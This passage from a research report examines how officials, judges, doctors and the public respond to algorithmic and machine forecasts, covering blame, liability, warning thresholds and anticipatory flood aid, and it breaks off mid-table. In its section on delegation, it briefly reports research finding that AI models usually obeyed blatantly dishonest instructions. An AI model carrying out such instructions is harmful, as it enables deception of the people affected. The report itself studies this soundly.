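Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then ran the experiment with civil servants. They again found no automation bias by their measure, but this time they found no selective adherence either. The experiment took place soon after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. They suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, recent events can change how officials use machine advice, and findings may not hold from one year to the next.

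The equivalent risk in forecasting world events is that an official accepts a high chance of unrest in a country with a reputation for instability but dismisses the same figure for an ally. No experiment seems to have tested this, but one could compare how far officials revise their forecasts for the two kinds of country.

### Judges with risk scores

The best evidence about real decisions comes from courts in Virginia. In the early 2000s the state began giving judges a score for the risk that certain offenders would commit another crime. For nonviolent offenders, a score below a cut-off came with a recommendation to avoid prison or jail. Judges could ignore the recommendation.

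Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders whose risk scores were just below the cut-off for recommending an alternative to prison or jail with those just above it. The two groups posed almost the same risk, so differences in their sentences should come mainly from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative received one.

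The scores did not produce the hoped-for benefits. Judges gave longer sentences to offenders with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, so overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed about the same. If this had kept more of the riskiest offenders locked up, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

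One reason is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. The table compares the scores' actual effect on sentences for young defendants, relative to older ones, with the effect in a simulation in which judges followed every recommendation.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Observed | If judges had always followed the recommendations |
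|---|---|---|
| chance of prison or jail | up 4 percentage points | up 15 percentage points |
| length of sentence | up 12% | up 53% |

Judges therefore imposed only about a quarter of the extra severity. They may still have trusted the scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame, so a judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still give a short sentence. A laboratory participant who is paid for accuracy has no such reason to depart from a good forecast.

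Any attempt to measure officials' reliance on forecasts has to distinguish believing a forecast from acting on it. A foreign minister who keeps an embassy open despite a 30% chance of a coup may believe the forecast completely and consider the embassy worth the risk. To learn whether the minister believes it, researchers would have to ask for the minister's own estimate of the probability as well as the decision.

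Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores affected racial disparities across the state, but disparities grew in the courts where the scores had most influence. This was partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores, which resembles the selective adherence that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found among citizens.

The judges' fading interest may also have been reasonable. Even under ideal conditions, Stevenson and Doleac's predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending. The scores did separate higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones, but it is unclear how much they added to what judges already knew. In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people.

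The Virginia results give reason to doubt projections that ignore officials' decisions. Stevenson and Doleac cite a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that using an algorithm to decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without increasing the jail population. Such projections usually assume that the algorithm replaces the judge. A ministry that estimates the value of a machine forecaster from its accuracy alone likewise assumes that the forecaster replaces the official.

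### What Italian policymakers prefer

Policymakers seem wary of work that an AI has produced alone, but they like AI work that experts have checked. In *GenAI*, Burlacu describes an experiment in which 813 Italian policymakers chose between summaries of existing scientific research. The experiment did not involve forecasts.

In the study described in *Policymaker Preferences for Scientific Evidence Synthesis* (Bazzoli, 2025), participants imagined that they had three months to develop a policy proposal and could spend part of a fixed budget on a summary of the evidence. They made eight choices, each between two summaries that differed in who produced them and could also differ in cost and delivery time.

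| Who produces the summary | Delivery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| experts | 2 weeks to 2 months | €1,000 to €4,000 |
| AI alone | 1 day to 2 weeks | €250 to €2,000 |
| AI, with review by experts | 1 week to 1 month | €500 to €3,000 |

The researchers described the AI to half the participants as an ordinary generative model. The other half read that it had been validated for the task, meaning that someone had checked its accuracy and reliability by comparing its output with experts' work.

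The policymakers strongly disliked summaries by AI alone, even after the analysis accounted for savings in money and time. They preferred AI with expert review to AI alone, and also to experts alone, at the same cost and speed. They were more willing to accept AI in both forms when told that the model had been validated. The effects varied with the policymakers' attitudes to AI, but not with their gender or institutional role. Burlacu does not give the size of any of these effects, and the full paper has not yet appeared.

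Himmelstein and Budescu's participants also liked a hybrid of human and machine advice best, but this preference did not affect how they revised their forecasts. The Italian policymakers never received a summary, so their choices may likewise be a poor predictor of how much an AI-written summary would influence them.

Applying the preference for expert review to forecasts is also risky. An expert who reviews a summary can catch an invented study or a misread result, but people who review an accurate forecast often make it worse. Officials may want expert review for both because it feels safer, or because a named expert then shares responsibility.

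The effect of validation is more encouraging. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment with the general public, describing the aircraft algorithm as well tested also made people more likely to change their answers, but by less than two percentage points. The Italian description may have had a larger effect, because it said what the test was. For a machine forecaster, the equivalent test would be a comparison with human forecasters on the same questions. But everyone in the validation group read the same reassuring statement, so the experiment can't show whether policymakers would tell a good validation from a poor one.

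Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) give some reason for doubt in *What policymakers want*. They varied the features of scientific evidence and asked policymakers for recommendations. The size of a programme's effect, its context and its feasibility had the most influence. They also varied the method of evaluation, which is closer to what a validation statement describes.

### How officials respond to disappointing evidence

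Warnings are usually unwelcome, so how officials respond to disappointing evidence of any kind is relevant here. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied people who attended World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, including government officials, aid agency staff, and researchers.

Participants first read about a development programme and spread probability over a range of effects it might have. They then saw research results and did the same again. The researchers randomly varied how large the measured effects were and how wide the confidence intervals were. (A confidence interval is a range around a result, and a narrow one means the result is more precise.)

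The officials began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of those expectations, although they said they knew less about the programmes. In this they resemble the official who thinks their errors have a spread of 5 points when the spread is really 20. Someone too sure of their first estimate will give too little weight to new evidence, whether from a study or a machine forecast.

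People in all three groups made two kinds of mistake. They revised their beliefs more when results were better than they expected than when results were worse. They also distinguished too little between precise and imprecise studies, although precise studies deserve more weight, as accurate forecasters do.

Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two biases together could lead someone to expect almost 10% more from a programme than a person who started with the same beliefs and reasoned correctly. The range that the biased person was 95% sure contained the true effect would also be 31% too narrow. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in either bias between officials, aid staff and researchers. The groups' different expectations may therefore come from the evidence they had seen before rather than from how they handled it.

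If the same bias affects forecasts, an official who expects a 10% chance of famine will revise that estimate more after seeing a forecast of 5% than after seeing one of 15%. This is an extrapolation, because Vivalt and Coville's participants judged programmes that many of them wanted to succeed. An official might feel differently about a coup in a hostile country.

The bias about precision is easier to apply to forecasters and may be easier to correct. People responded more to precision when results came with sample sizes than when they came with equivalent confidence intervals. Officials might likewise find a forecaster's record easier to judge if they know whether it covers 40 resolved questions or 4,000.

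Bad news may also make officials less willing to use the source it came from. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, ran a large field experiment and found that a widely used intervention did not work. They then showed the result to policymakers, who had been too optimistic about it. The policymakers rightly lowered their estimates of the intervention, but they also became less keen on running experiments.

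The American public, by contrast, still strongly supported policy experiments after hearing the disappointing result, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research. But people lost some trust in the institutions that had run the trial, particularly in their competence and integrity. An official who wants fewer experiments may be anticipating that loss of trust.

A more innocent explanation for the officials' response is that they doubted the study. It is reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts a strong belief, and someone who doubts one experiment may see less value in others. In May 2026 Briscese and List published a plan for a second experiment with policymakers that should help to separate the two explanations. The experiment uses an existing study of messages meant to increase retirement saving, and gives some participants explicit information about how reliable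 the study's methods are. If this information restores their interest in experiments, doubt about the study is the more likely cause.

This reaction differs from losing trust in a model after it makes a mistake, because the field experiment worked as intended. An accurate forecaster could still lose users if its forecasts were repeatedly unwelcome. The policymakers did revise their estimates, so a study that measured only revisions would miss this effect. It would also need to check whether officials asked for another forecast.

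### What separates officials from lay participants

Experience seems to make people stick to their own answers. Logg's professionals moved less towards advice than online workers did, and the cadets changed their answers less often than the public. This helped the cadets avoid bad advice, but it appears to have hurt the professionals. The same reluctance would protect officials from poor machine forecasts, but they would also miss the benefit of good ones. This reluctance now does more harm than it used to when officials forecast events in the next few months, because the leading systems are more accurate than most officials on these events.

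The experiments also did not measure whether or how officials would report a machine forecast to their superiors. Vivalt and Coville point out that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and rely on briefings from more junior people like those in their sample. The first official to read a forecast may therefore have to decide whether to pass it on. A junior official could privately give it a weight of 0.8 and still leave it out of the briefing.

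The stakes were low in every setting except the Virginia courts. Logg's professionals could win an iPad, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade. Earlier experiments suggest that higher stakes could either increase or decrease reliance on algorithms. People followed algorithms more when their pay depended on performance, but they had a stronger preference for human advice when a decision mattered to them personally. Officials also face blame for bad outcomes, unlike participants in an anonymous survey.

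Finally, the officials who take part in research may not be typical of officials in general. About 45% of the cadets whom Kahn and colleagues invited completed the survey. At Vivalt and Coville's workshops the figure was 31%, mainly because the researchers could interview people only during breaks. Everyone at those workshops was also already interested in evaluating policy. The Italian researchers planned to contact about 13,000 policymakers, and if they did, the 813 who took part were about 6%. People who dislike AI may have been less willing to answer a survey about it, so Italian policymakers as a whole could be even more averse to AI-written summaries than this sample.

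## How does the prospect of blame affect the use of machine forecasts?

An official can believe a machine forecast and still not act on it, because they may have to defend the decision later to a minister, a court or a newspaper. Fear of blame may lead them to reject a good forecast because relying on a computer would look careless, or to follow a poor one because ignoring it would look worse. Experiments give some support to both possibilities, but less to the common belief that officials can avoid blame by citing an algorithm's advice.

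### Which mistakes carry the blame

Suppose a machine forecaster gives a 30% chance of a coup, and an ambassador has to decide whether to send the embassy's staff home.

| | Turns out well | Turns out badly |
|---|---|---|
| follows the warning | there is a coup and the staff are safe | there is no coup, and the evacuation wasted money and offended the host government |
| overrides the warning | there is no coup and the embassy keeps working | there is a coup and staff are hurt |

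Inquiries usually look only at the right-hand column. How people judge the decision determines which of that column's two cells is worse for the ambassador.

| What people ask afterwards | Which choice they blame more when it turns out badly |
|---|---|
| How much harm resulted? | overriding, since injuries are worse than wasted flights |
| Did the ambassador do what colleagues normally do? | following while machine forecasts are unusual, overriding once they are routine |
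| Did the ambassador use the available information? | overriding, unless there was a good reason on record |
| Did the ambassador exercise personal judgment? | following |

A fairer test would ignore the result, since one outcome proves little, and ask whether an evacuation was worthwhile at a 30% chance.

A simple calculation shows how blame can distort a decision. Let a false alarm cost the official one unit of blame and an unheeded coup *M* units. If *p* is the chance of a coup, an official who cares only about avoiding blame will evacuate when *pM* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

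*p* > 1 / (1 + *M*).

This official waits until the chance of a coup reaches 50% if a missed coup and a false alarm carry equal blame, but acts at 10% if a missed coup carries nine times as much. A $3 billion precaution that would prevent a $100 billion loss is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 3%, but an official will act that early only if a missed disaster carries about 32 times as much blame as a false alarm.

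A written forecast can change this calculation even if it changes nobody's beliefs. Without one, the ambassador can claim that nobody saw the coup coming, and *M* might be 2. With a 30% warning on file, *M* might be 9, which lowers the threshold for acting from 33% to 10%. Having a forecast therefore makes officials more willing to act, but this added exposure to blame also gives them a reason not to request one.

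### Doctors who consult a computer

The most detailed experiments are about medicine, where malpractice cases require people to judge a decision after it has gone wrong. In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) asked people to rate doctors described in short scenarios. Participants thought less of a doctor who used a computerised diagnostic aid than of one who made the diagnosis alone. A doctor who asked an expert colleague did not face the same penalty, so participants seem to have objected to the computer rather than to seeking help.

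That comparison concerns the decision to consult a machine. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) examined how people judge a doctor who follows or rejects a machine's advice. In March 2020 they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed their checks. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a drug or five times that dose, and the doctor gave either the recommended dose or the other one. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

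Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the verdict to lay jurors.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
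|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI's support from that of medical custom. In 2020, doctors scored 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose they gave than if it had advised against it, whether the dose was standard or unusual. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one raised the score by only 0.68 points. In the American replication, both effects were much smaller, at 0.42 points for the AI's support and 0.29 for the standard dose. Differences between the samples could explain the drop just as well as a change in attitudes could.

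All four groups thought accepting standard advice was clearly more reasonable than rejecting it. When the AI recommended something unusual, accepting the advice helped the doctor a little in 2020 but made no significant difference in any of the later groups. This matters for forecasts because most warnings are unusual advice. An official who follows a forecast of a coup can't also cite custom in their defense, as they could if they followed a forecast that nothing would happen, and may be no safer from blame than an official who ignores the warning.

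These results are compatible with Shaffer's, because Tobia and colleagues did not include a doctor who had never consulted an AI. Together, the studies suggest that a doctor may look best by not consulting an AI, but should usually follow its advice after consulting it. This conclusion is tentative, since the studies took place years apart and one measured general impressions while the others measured legal reasonableness.

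How a doctor uses AI also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which mock jurors judged a hypothetical malpractice case against a radiologist. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty when the radiologist read the scan only once, after an AI alert. The figure fell to 53% when the radiologist read the scan first without AI and again after the alert, although the conclusion was equally wrong. An official who writes down a forecast before seeing the machine's might gain similar protection.

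*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, mentions that the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have been a factor. The review points out that a doctor could be liable for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice, and it supports recording the reasons for either choice.

### Does following an algorithm protect a public official?

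Many legal scholars and ethicists expect officials to follow algorithms for political cover. Officials who follow a machine can blame it if the decision goes wrong, but they have no such excuse if they overrule a machine that was right. Two American survey experiments tested this with a story in which a judge grants probation to a repeat drunk driver who then kills a pedestrian.

In the first experiment, from 2021, about 2,800 people rated how much they blamed the judge. Compared with when the judge had decided without advice, ratings were higher by 9% of the scale when the judge had followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation, and by 6% of the scale when the judge had overruled a recommendation of jail. The difference between following and overruling was not significant, and advice from a probation officer had a similar effect to advice from an algorithm. People also blamed the algorithm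 for its bad advice, but they did not blame the judge less because of it.

The increases were small, and in a second experiment with about 1,400 people they were no longer significant. Neither experiment found that following the algorithm reduced blame. Some people seem to have thought that a judge who followed it had neglected the duty to decide personally. People with the most trust in experts blamed a judge who overruled the algorithm about a third more than people with the least trust did, so an official's safest choice may depend on who is assigning the blame.

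The story covers only one kind of mistake. If a judge jails someone who would have stayed sober, nobody finds out. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to be harsh whatever the algorithm recommends, just as an official has a reason to keep raising alarms if nobody notices the false ones.

Judges in Kentucky behaved as if a recommendation protected them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in the state, where judges could already see each defendant's predicted risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had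 no risk factors, although the risk score gave judges no new information about them.

Albright argues that the recommendation left judges with less to lose from mistakes, because whoever designed it would take part of the blame. Judges may also have read it as the state's preference, which could change their decisions even if they did not fear blame. Under either explanation, the recommendation influenced them in a way that a prediction alone had not. A rule that staff should leave when the chance of a coup reaches 25% protects an ambassador from blame better than a forecast of 30% alone, which is one attraction of agreeing triggers in advance.

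### Handing the decision to a machine

Machines may protect people from blame better when they take over a task entirely. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another person's pay. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the participants. Afterwards, participants could reward or punish each other.

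Feier and colleagues found that when a delegate did badly, people punished the delegator less if the delegate was a machine. When the delegate did well, its type made no difference. Participants did not seem to foresee this leniency, since they delegated to machines about as often as to people. The study therefore does not show that people delegate to machines to reduce their punishment.

People may also want to escape their own sense of responsibility. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) asked 5,639 people to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven. One group could delegate the decision to an AI and another to a fellow participant, and neither group would learn what the delegate chose. Participants delegated significantly more often to the AI. They also rated the AI's moral abilities more highly when they could delegate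 to it, especially when real money was at stake. Hüholt and Szech suggest that participants talked themselves into this higher opinion of the AI to justify delegating.

People may also use AI to avoid blame for selfish or dishonest choices. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and a stranger, and about 35% chose to involve ChatGPT even though this took much longer. Those who did gave the stranger significantly less, although selfish people may have been more likely to involve it. In research described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, human agents fully obeyed blatantly dishonest instructions only 25% to 40% of the time, while AI models usually obeyed them. Irlenbusch reports that in the same line of research, people were more likely to request dishonest behavior when they could give the AI a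 general goal instead of an explicit instruction, because this left their intentions unclear.

The apparent conflict with the experiments on judges may come from the difference between delegating and taking advice. A person who delegates can claim that the machine made the decision, but a judge who takes advice still makes the decision. Officials who use a machine forecaster also decide for themselves, so they should not count on the leniency that Feier's participants received.

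### Why the same fear leads to opposite choices

People who want to avoid blame choose the option that would be easier to defend if it proved wrong. A diplomat whose colleagues never use machine forecasts would find it hard to justify a needless evacuation based on one. If the ministry circulates such forecasts every week, the same diplomat would find it harder to justify ignoring a warning that proved correct. The diplomat's decision can therefore change even if the forecast's accuracy and the diplomat's trust in it stay the same.

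How much control officials have also affects how they use forecasts. Irlenbusch cites a 2022 study by Allen and Choudhury in which experienced workers were more averse to algorithms because they felt more accountable for the consequences of accepting bad advice. Their caution is understandable if they have to answer for a system they neither built nor fully understand. A junior official with little authority may prefer to pass the forecast to a superior, who then has to respond to it. This looks like deference to the machine, but the official may not believe the forecast.

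Blame also depends on what people can see later. Officials are more likely to defer to the machine if an auditor can compare every decision with its output, and more likely to do nothing if the auditor sees only failed precautions. Greater trust in the forecaster would solve neither problem, because officials would still need to expect that they could defend a reasonable decision after a bad result.

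### What the public accepts

Governments have some reason to fear a backlash. In 2020 the UK government abandoned an algorithm that had predicted students' exam grades, after widespread criticism. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over the childcare-benefits scandal. In both cases an algorithm had affected individuals directly, whereas a forecast of how likely a war is would be used to inform a minister.

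Surveys find more doubt than enthusiasm about government use of AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports on a 2025 survey that asked people across OECD member countries whether such use would achieve six good outcomes.

| Outcome | Share confident that governments will achieve it |
|---|---|
| services better suited to individual needs | 43% |
| lower costs | 42% |
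| human oversight and final decisions in critical areas | 37% |
| fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| openness about how and where governments use AI | 34% |
| protection of personal information | 32% |

About 35% of people were not confident about any of the six items, and 22% were confident about five or six. On human oversight, 37% were confident and 36% were not. Up to a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they did not know, so many opinions are probably weak. The survey asked about government AI in general, and someone who objects to an AI deciding benefit claims may not mind one that forecasts floods.

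Experiments suggest that people care about control as well as results. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the UK descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel they had less control. Trust and perceived control both fell sharply when the descriptions stressed that nobody could assess or challenge the AI's decisions, or easily return the work to humans.

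Acceptance also depends on who would otherwise decide. *Ad Machina* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) asked about 2,500 Americans whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. People who had read that a president from the opposing party appointed the chair were more supportive than those who had read that their own party's president did. Some support for AI may therefore come from distrust of a particular official, and could disappear after an election.

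Information can change these attitudes. In a field experiment with more than 1,500 American online workers, reading about AI's benefits or harms shifted their support for its use in public policy, and the change was still detectable days later. Being managed by an algorithm did not change their support. A government that explains what its forecasting system does, including its failures, could therefore influence public opinion more than one that waits for people to get used to AI.

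### Principle or excuse?

Officials can refuse to defer to machines for reasons unrelated to blame. Citizens may be owed an explanation for a decision, have a right to contest it, and expect somebody they can vote out to take responsibility. Sceptics reply that such principles are excuses for officials who dislike being second-guessed. Both views can be correct, because a sound principle can also serve an official's interests. It helps to ask what each principle requires when the machine supplies only a probability and an official makes the decision.

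The duty to give reasons is strongest when a decision concerns a particular person. A prisoner who is denied parole deserves to know more than a risk score. A minister who evacuates an embassy can give adequate reasons by citing the 30% forecast, the forecaster's record on similar questions and the danger to staff. People already accept school closures based on storm forecasts, although few could explain the weather model. But the duty does rule out presenting the machine's written rationale as a full account of how it reached the number, because the rationale may be incomplete.

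The right to contest a decision also depends on whom it affects. Nobody has a personal right to appeal against a forecast of inflation, and people can eventually compare such forecasts with actual inflation. But a government that froze someone's assets because of a forecast about their future conduct should give that person a chance to challenge it. Secrecy makes even general forecasts harder to criticise, so other departments or a parliamentary committee should be able to see the exact question, the main evidence and the forecaster's record.

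Democratic responsibility gives officials authority over the decision, but not over the facts. A forecaster can estimate a 5% chance of an epidemic, while elected officials decide how much to spend on reducing it. This division no longer holds when a system reports "high risk" instead of a number, because whoever set the cutoff has already decided how much risk is acceptable. In Kentucky, the cutoff between moderate and high risk determined which defendants received a lenient recommendation.

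The concern about dependence, which Wuttke and colleagues also raise, applies even when a forecast only informs a decision. A ministry that lays off its own analysts may keep the formal right to reject a machine forecast but have nobody left who can tell when it should. This is a reason to maintain some independent expertise, but not to give an accurate forecast too little weight.

A principle is more likely to be an excuse if the official applies it only to machines. A minister who rejects a machine's 30% forecast because its reasoning is unclear, but acts on an ambassador's unexplained hunch, is not really defending the duty to give reasons. Asking officials to record their own probability alongside the decision would expose some of these cases. An official who writes 5% thinks the machine's forecast is too high, and a principle about democratic responsibility can't justify that belief.

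## What has led governments to act on forecasts, and would it work for language-model warnings?

Governments have acted quickly on forecasts when someone had decided in advance what action a forecast would trigger, or when frequent outcomes had shown how good the forecasts were. Without either condition, they have mostly ignored forecasts, even accurate ones. A language model's warning about AI would usually meet neither condition, so better accuracy alone is unlikely to make officials act on it.

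### How likely is likely enough?

Weather forecasters have long used a simple rule to decide when a probability justifies action. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would prevent and *p* the probability of the event. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average and taking the precaution costs *C*, so the precaution is worthwhile when

*p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose a ministry can spend $2 million to prevent a loss of $100 million. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 2%, so a reliable warning of a 5% chance justifies it. If the ministry acts on 100 such warnings, it spends $200 million and prevents about five losses, which would have totaled $500 million. About 95 of the warnings are false alarms, but the ministry is still about $300 million better off.

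*L* includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If the precaution stops half the damage, the threshold doubles to 4%.

Now suppose the official responsible initially puts the chance at 0.5% and gives the 5% warning a weight of 0.2. The new estimate is

0.5% + 0.2 × (5% − 0.5%) = 1.4%,

which is below 2%, so the official does nothing. The warning has nearly tripled the official's estimate without changing the decision. Even the typical weight on advice of about 0.3 gives only 1.85%. The official acts only if the weight is above one third.

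Someone who gives good advice too little weight in a forecasting contest still gets part of its value, but an official who does the same can lose all of it when a decision depends on a threshold. The official may be right to doubt the forecaster, though. If the true chance of the predicted event is 0.5%, acting on 100 such warnings costs $200 million and prevents only about $50 million in losses.

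### Does crying wolf matter?

The rule assumes that people keep responding after false alarms. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to the fable. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour cost the village $60, while a wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs it $600. Under the rule, the boy should call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even if nine calls in ten are false. But the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

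Roulston and Smith then work out the best warning threshold when false alarms make people less willing to respond. In their simplest case, forecasts of every probability are equally common, the precaution costs almost nothing, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold *t* for issuing a warning. The warnings then prevent this share of the losses:

*t*(1 − *t*²).

The share of losses that warnings prevent is the share of people who respond multiplied by the share of losses that occur after a warning. It peaks at only 38%, when the warning threshold *t* is about 58%. With a threshold of 10%, warnings prevent about 10% of losses, because hardly anyone responds. Roulston and Smith point out that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

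However, raising the threshold helps little when the event is rare and people respond only to near-certain warnings. In that case, Roulston and Smith's best threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%. They also had to assume how quickly people stop responding, because nobody had measured it well.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, had 354 psychology students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of a freeze was 20% or more. A computer advised most participants when to salt. LeClerc varied how likely a freeze had to be before the computer advised salting, and whether participants also saw the probability of a freeze.

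| Chance of a freeze at which the computer advised salting | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Average expected cost per night, advice only | Average expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants without advice averaged $1,084 in costs, while exactly following advice based on a 20% threshold would have cost $920. Raising the threshold to 30% did not significantly change people's decisions. Adding the probability to the 20% advice made people follow it more often and saved $59 a night. The paper therefore recommends stating the probability over slightly reducing the number of false alarms.

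Participants' stated trust was a poor guide here too. They rated the 40% advice as slightly more trustworthy than the 20% advice but followed it less, and following it exactly would have cost them more.

The experiment supports giving officials the probability along with the warning, but it did not test probabilities anywhere near 5%, at which 95% of warnings are false alarms. The students also saw freezing nights regularly. An official who gets one 5% warning a year has a 60% chance of seeing only false alarms in the first ten years, and no experiment here shows that stating the probability would keep that official responding.

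### Why hurricane forecasters adopted AI quickly

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in its daily work in late June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of its "consensus aids", which blend several models' forecasts of a storm's path and strength. The center's operations chief, Dan Brown, ranks DeepMind's model among its best, according to a news agency report, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026). On average, the model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

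Several conditions made this easy. Forecasters can check a new model's forecasts against each storm within days, so they soon learn how good it is. They already had a method for combining models, so they could add one without having to trust it completely. They also still write the official forecast. Brown told the agency that individual models' predictions can change wildly from one run to the next, and that specialists use aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's current structure.

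However, the adopters were professional forecasters, and accepting a better forecast is different from acting on one. LeClerc cites reports that 40% of Gulf Coast residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders as Hurricane Ike approached in 2008. The center's experience is good evidence that experts will use an accurate machine when they can check its results, but weaker evidence that ministers will do the same.

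### Deciding before the flood

In 2020, the United Nations agreed on how it would respond to flooding in Bangladesh before anyone knew whether a flood was coming. According to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*, the UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June. The plan set two triggers, which were forecast levels at which a specified action would follow.

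On 4 July, a forecast put the chance of severe flooding on the Jamuna River about ten days later at more than 50%. The forecast triggered the release of $5.2 million to three UN agencies, which began checking who should receive help. On 11 July, a second forecast indicated that the river would rise at least 0.85 metres above the government's danger level within five days. The World Food Programme began sending money to people's phones on 14 July, three days before the expected peak. In the previous year's flood, similar payments had arrived about 100 days after the peak.

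The people who designed the triggers had data to test them on. The Centre for Humanitarian Data compared past forecasts with records of flooding since 1987 to see which forecasts matched real floods and which were false alarms. It also checked how well the two triggers worked together, since a readiness signal is wasted if the second trigger rarely follows. The aid agencies then revised the thresholds.

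Pople, Hill and colleagues studied the payments in *The Importance of Being Early?* (2026). The money went to 23,434 poor households and covered about two weeks' food. During the flood, about 11% of the households that received it went a whole day without eating, against 29% of comparison households. Recipients were also more likely to move people and livestock to safety. Three months later, their children were about 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the previous day.

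The study was not randomised. The comparison households were on the same aid lists but had no working account with the programme's only payment company, so they may have differed in other ways. Some households received their money after the peak, and the figures on going without food rely on what people remembered five months later. Most importantly, Pople and colleagues compared early money with no money, so they could not show that early money did more good than the same amount sent later.

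Another study in Bangladesh came closer to that comparison, with mixed results. The Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods* reports that people paid early did not borrow less than people who received only the usual aid, and were more likely to be unable to work for a long period after the flood. The payment may have been too small. The Bangladesh pilot is therefore strong evidence that a trigger can make institutions act sooner, but weaker evidence of how much people benefit.

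One feature of the pilot made false alarms easier to accept. If no flood had come, the money would still have gone to poor people. Suppose an aid payment costs *C*, does *B* worth of good if there is a flood and *V* worth of good if there is not. Paying is then worthwhile when

*p* > (*C* − *V*) / (*B* − *V*).

If a $100 payment does $200 of good in a flood and none otherwise, it is worth making only when the chance of a flood is above 50%. If it does $70 of good even without a flood, that threshold falls to 23%. Governments can therefore make low-probability warnings easier to act on by choosing precautions that are useful anyway.

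### Accurate forecasts that nobody used

Between 2010 and 2020, US intelligence agencies built a good source of forecasts without deciding who would use it. About 4,300 staff made roughly 190,000 forecasts on an internal prediction market, where they traded points on future events. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that these forecasts were more accurate than predictions in traditional intelligence reports. But one interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to use the output of a second programme, which had produced the first superforecasters.

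Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national-security professionals to find out why.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
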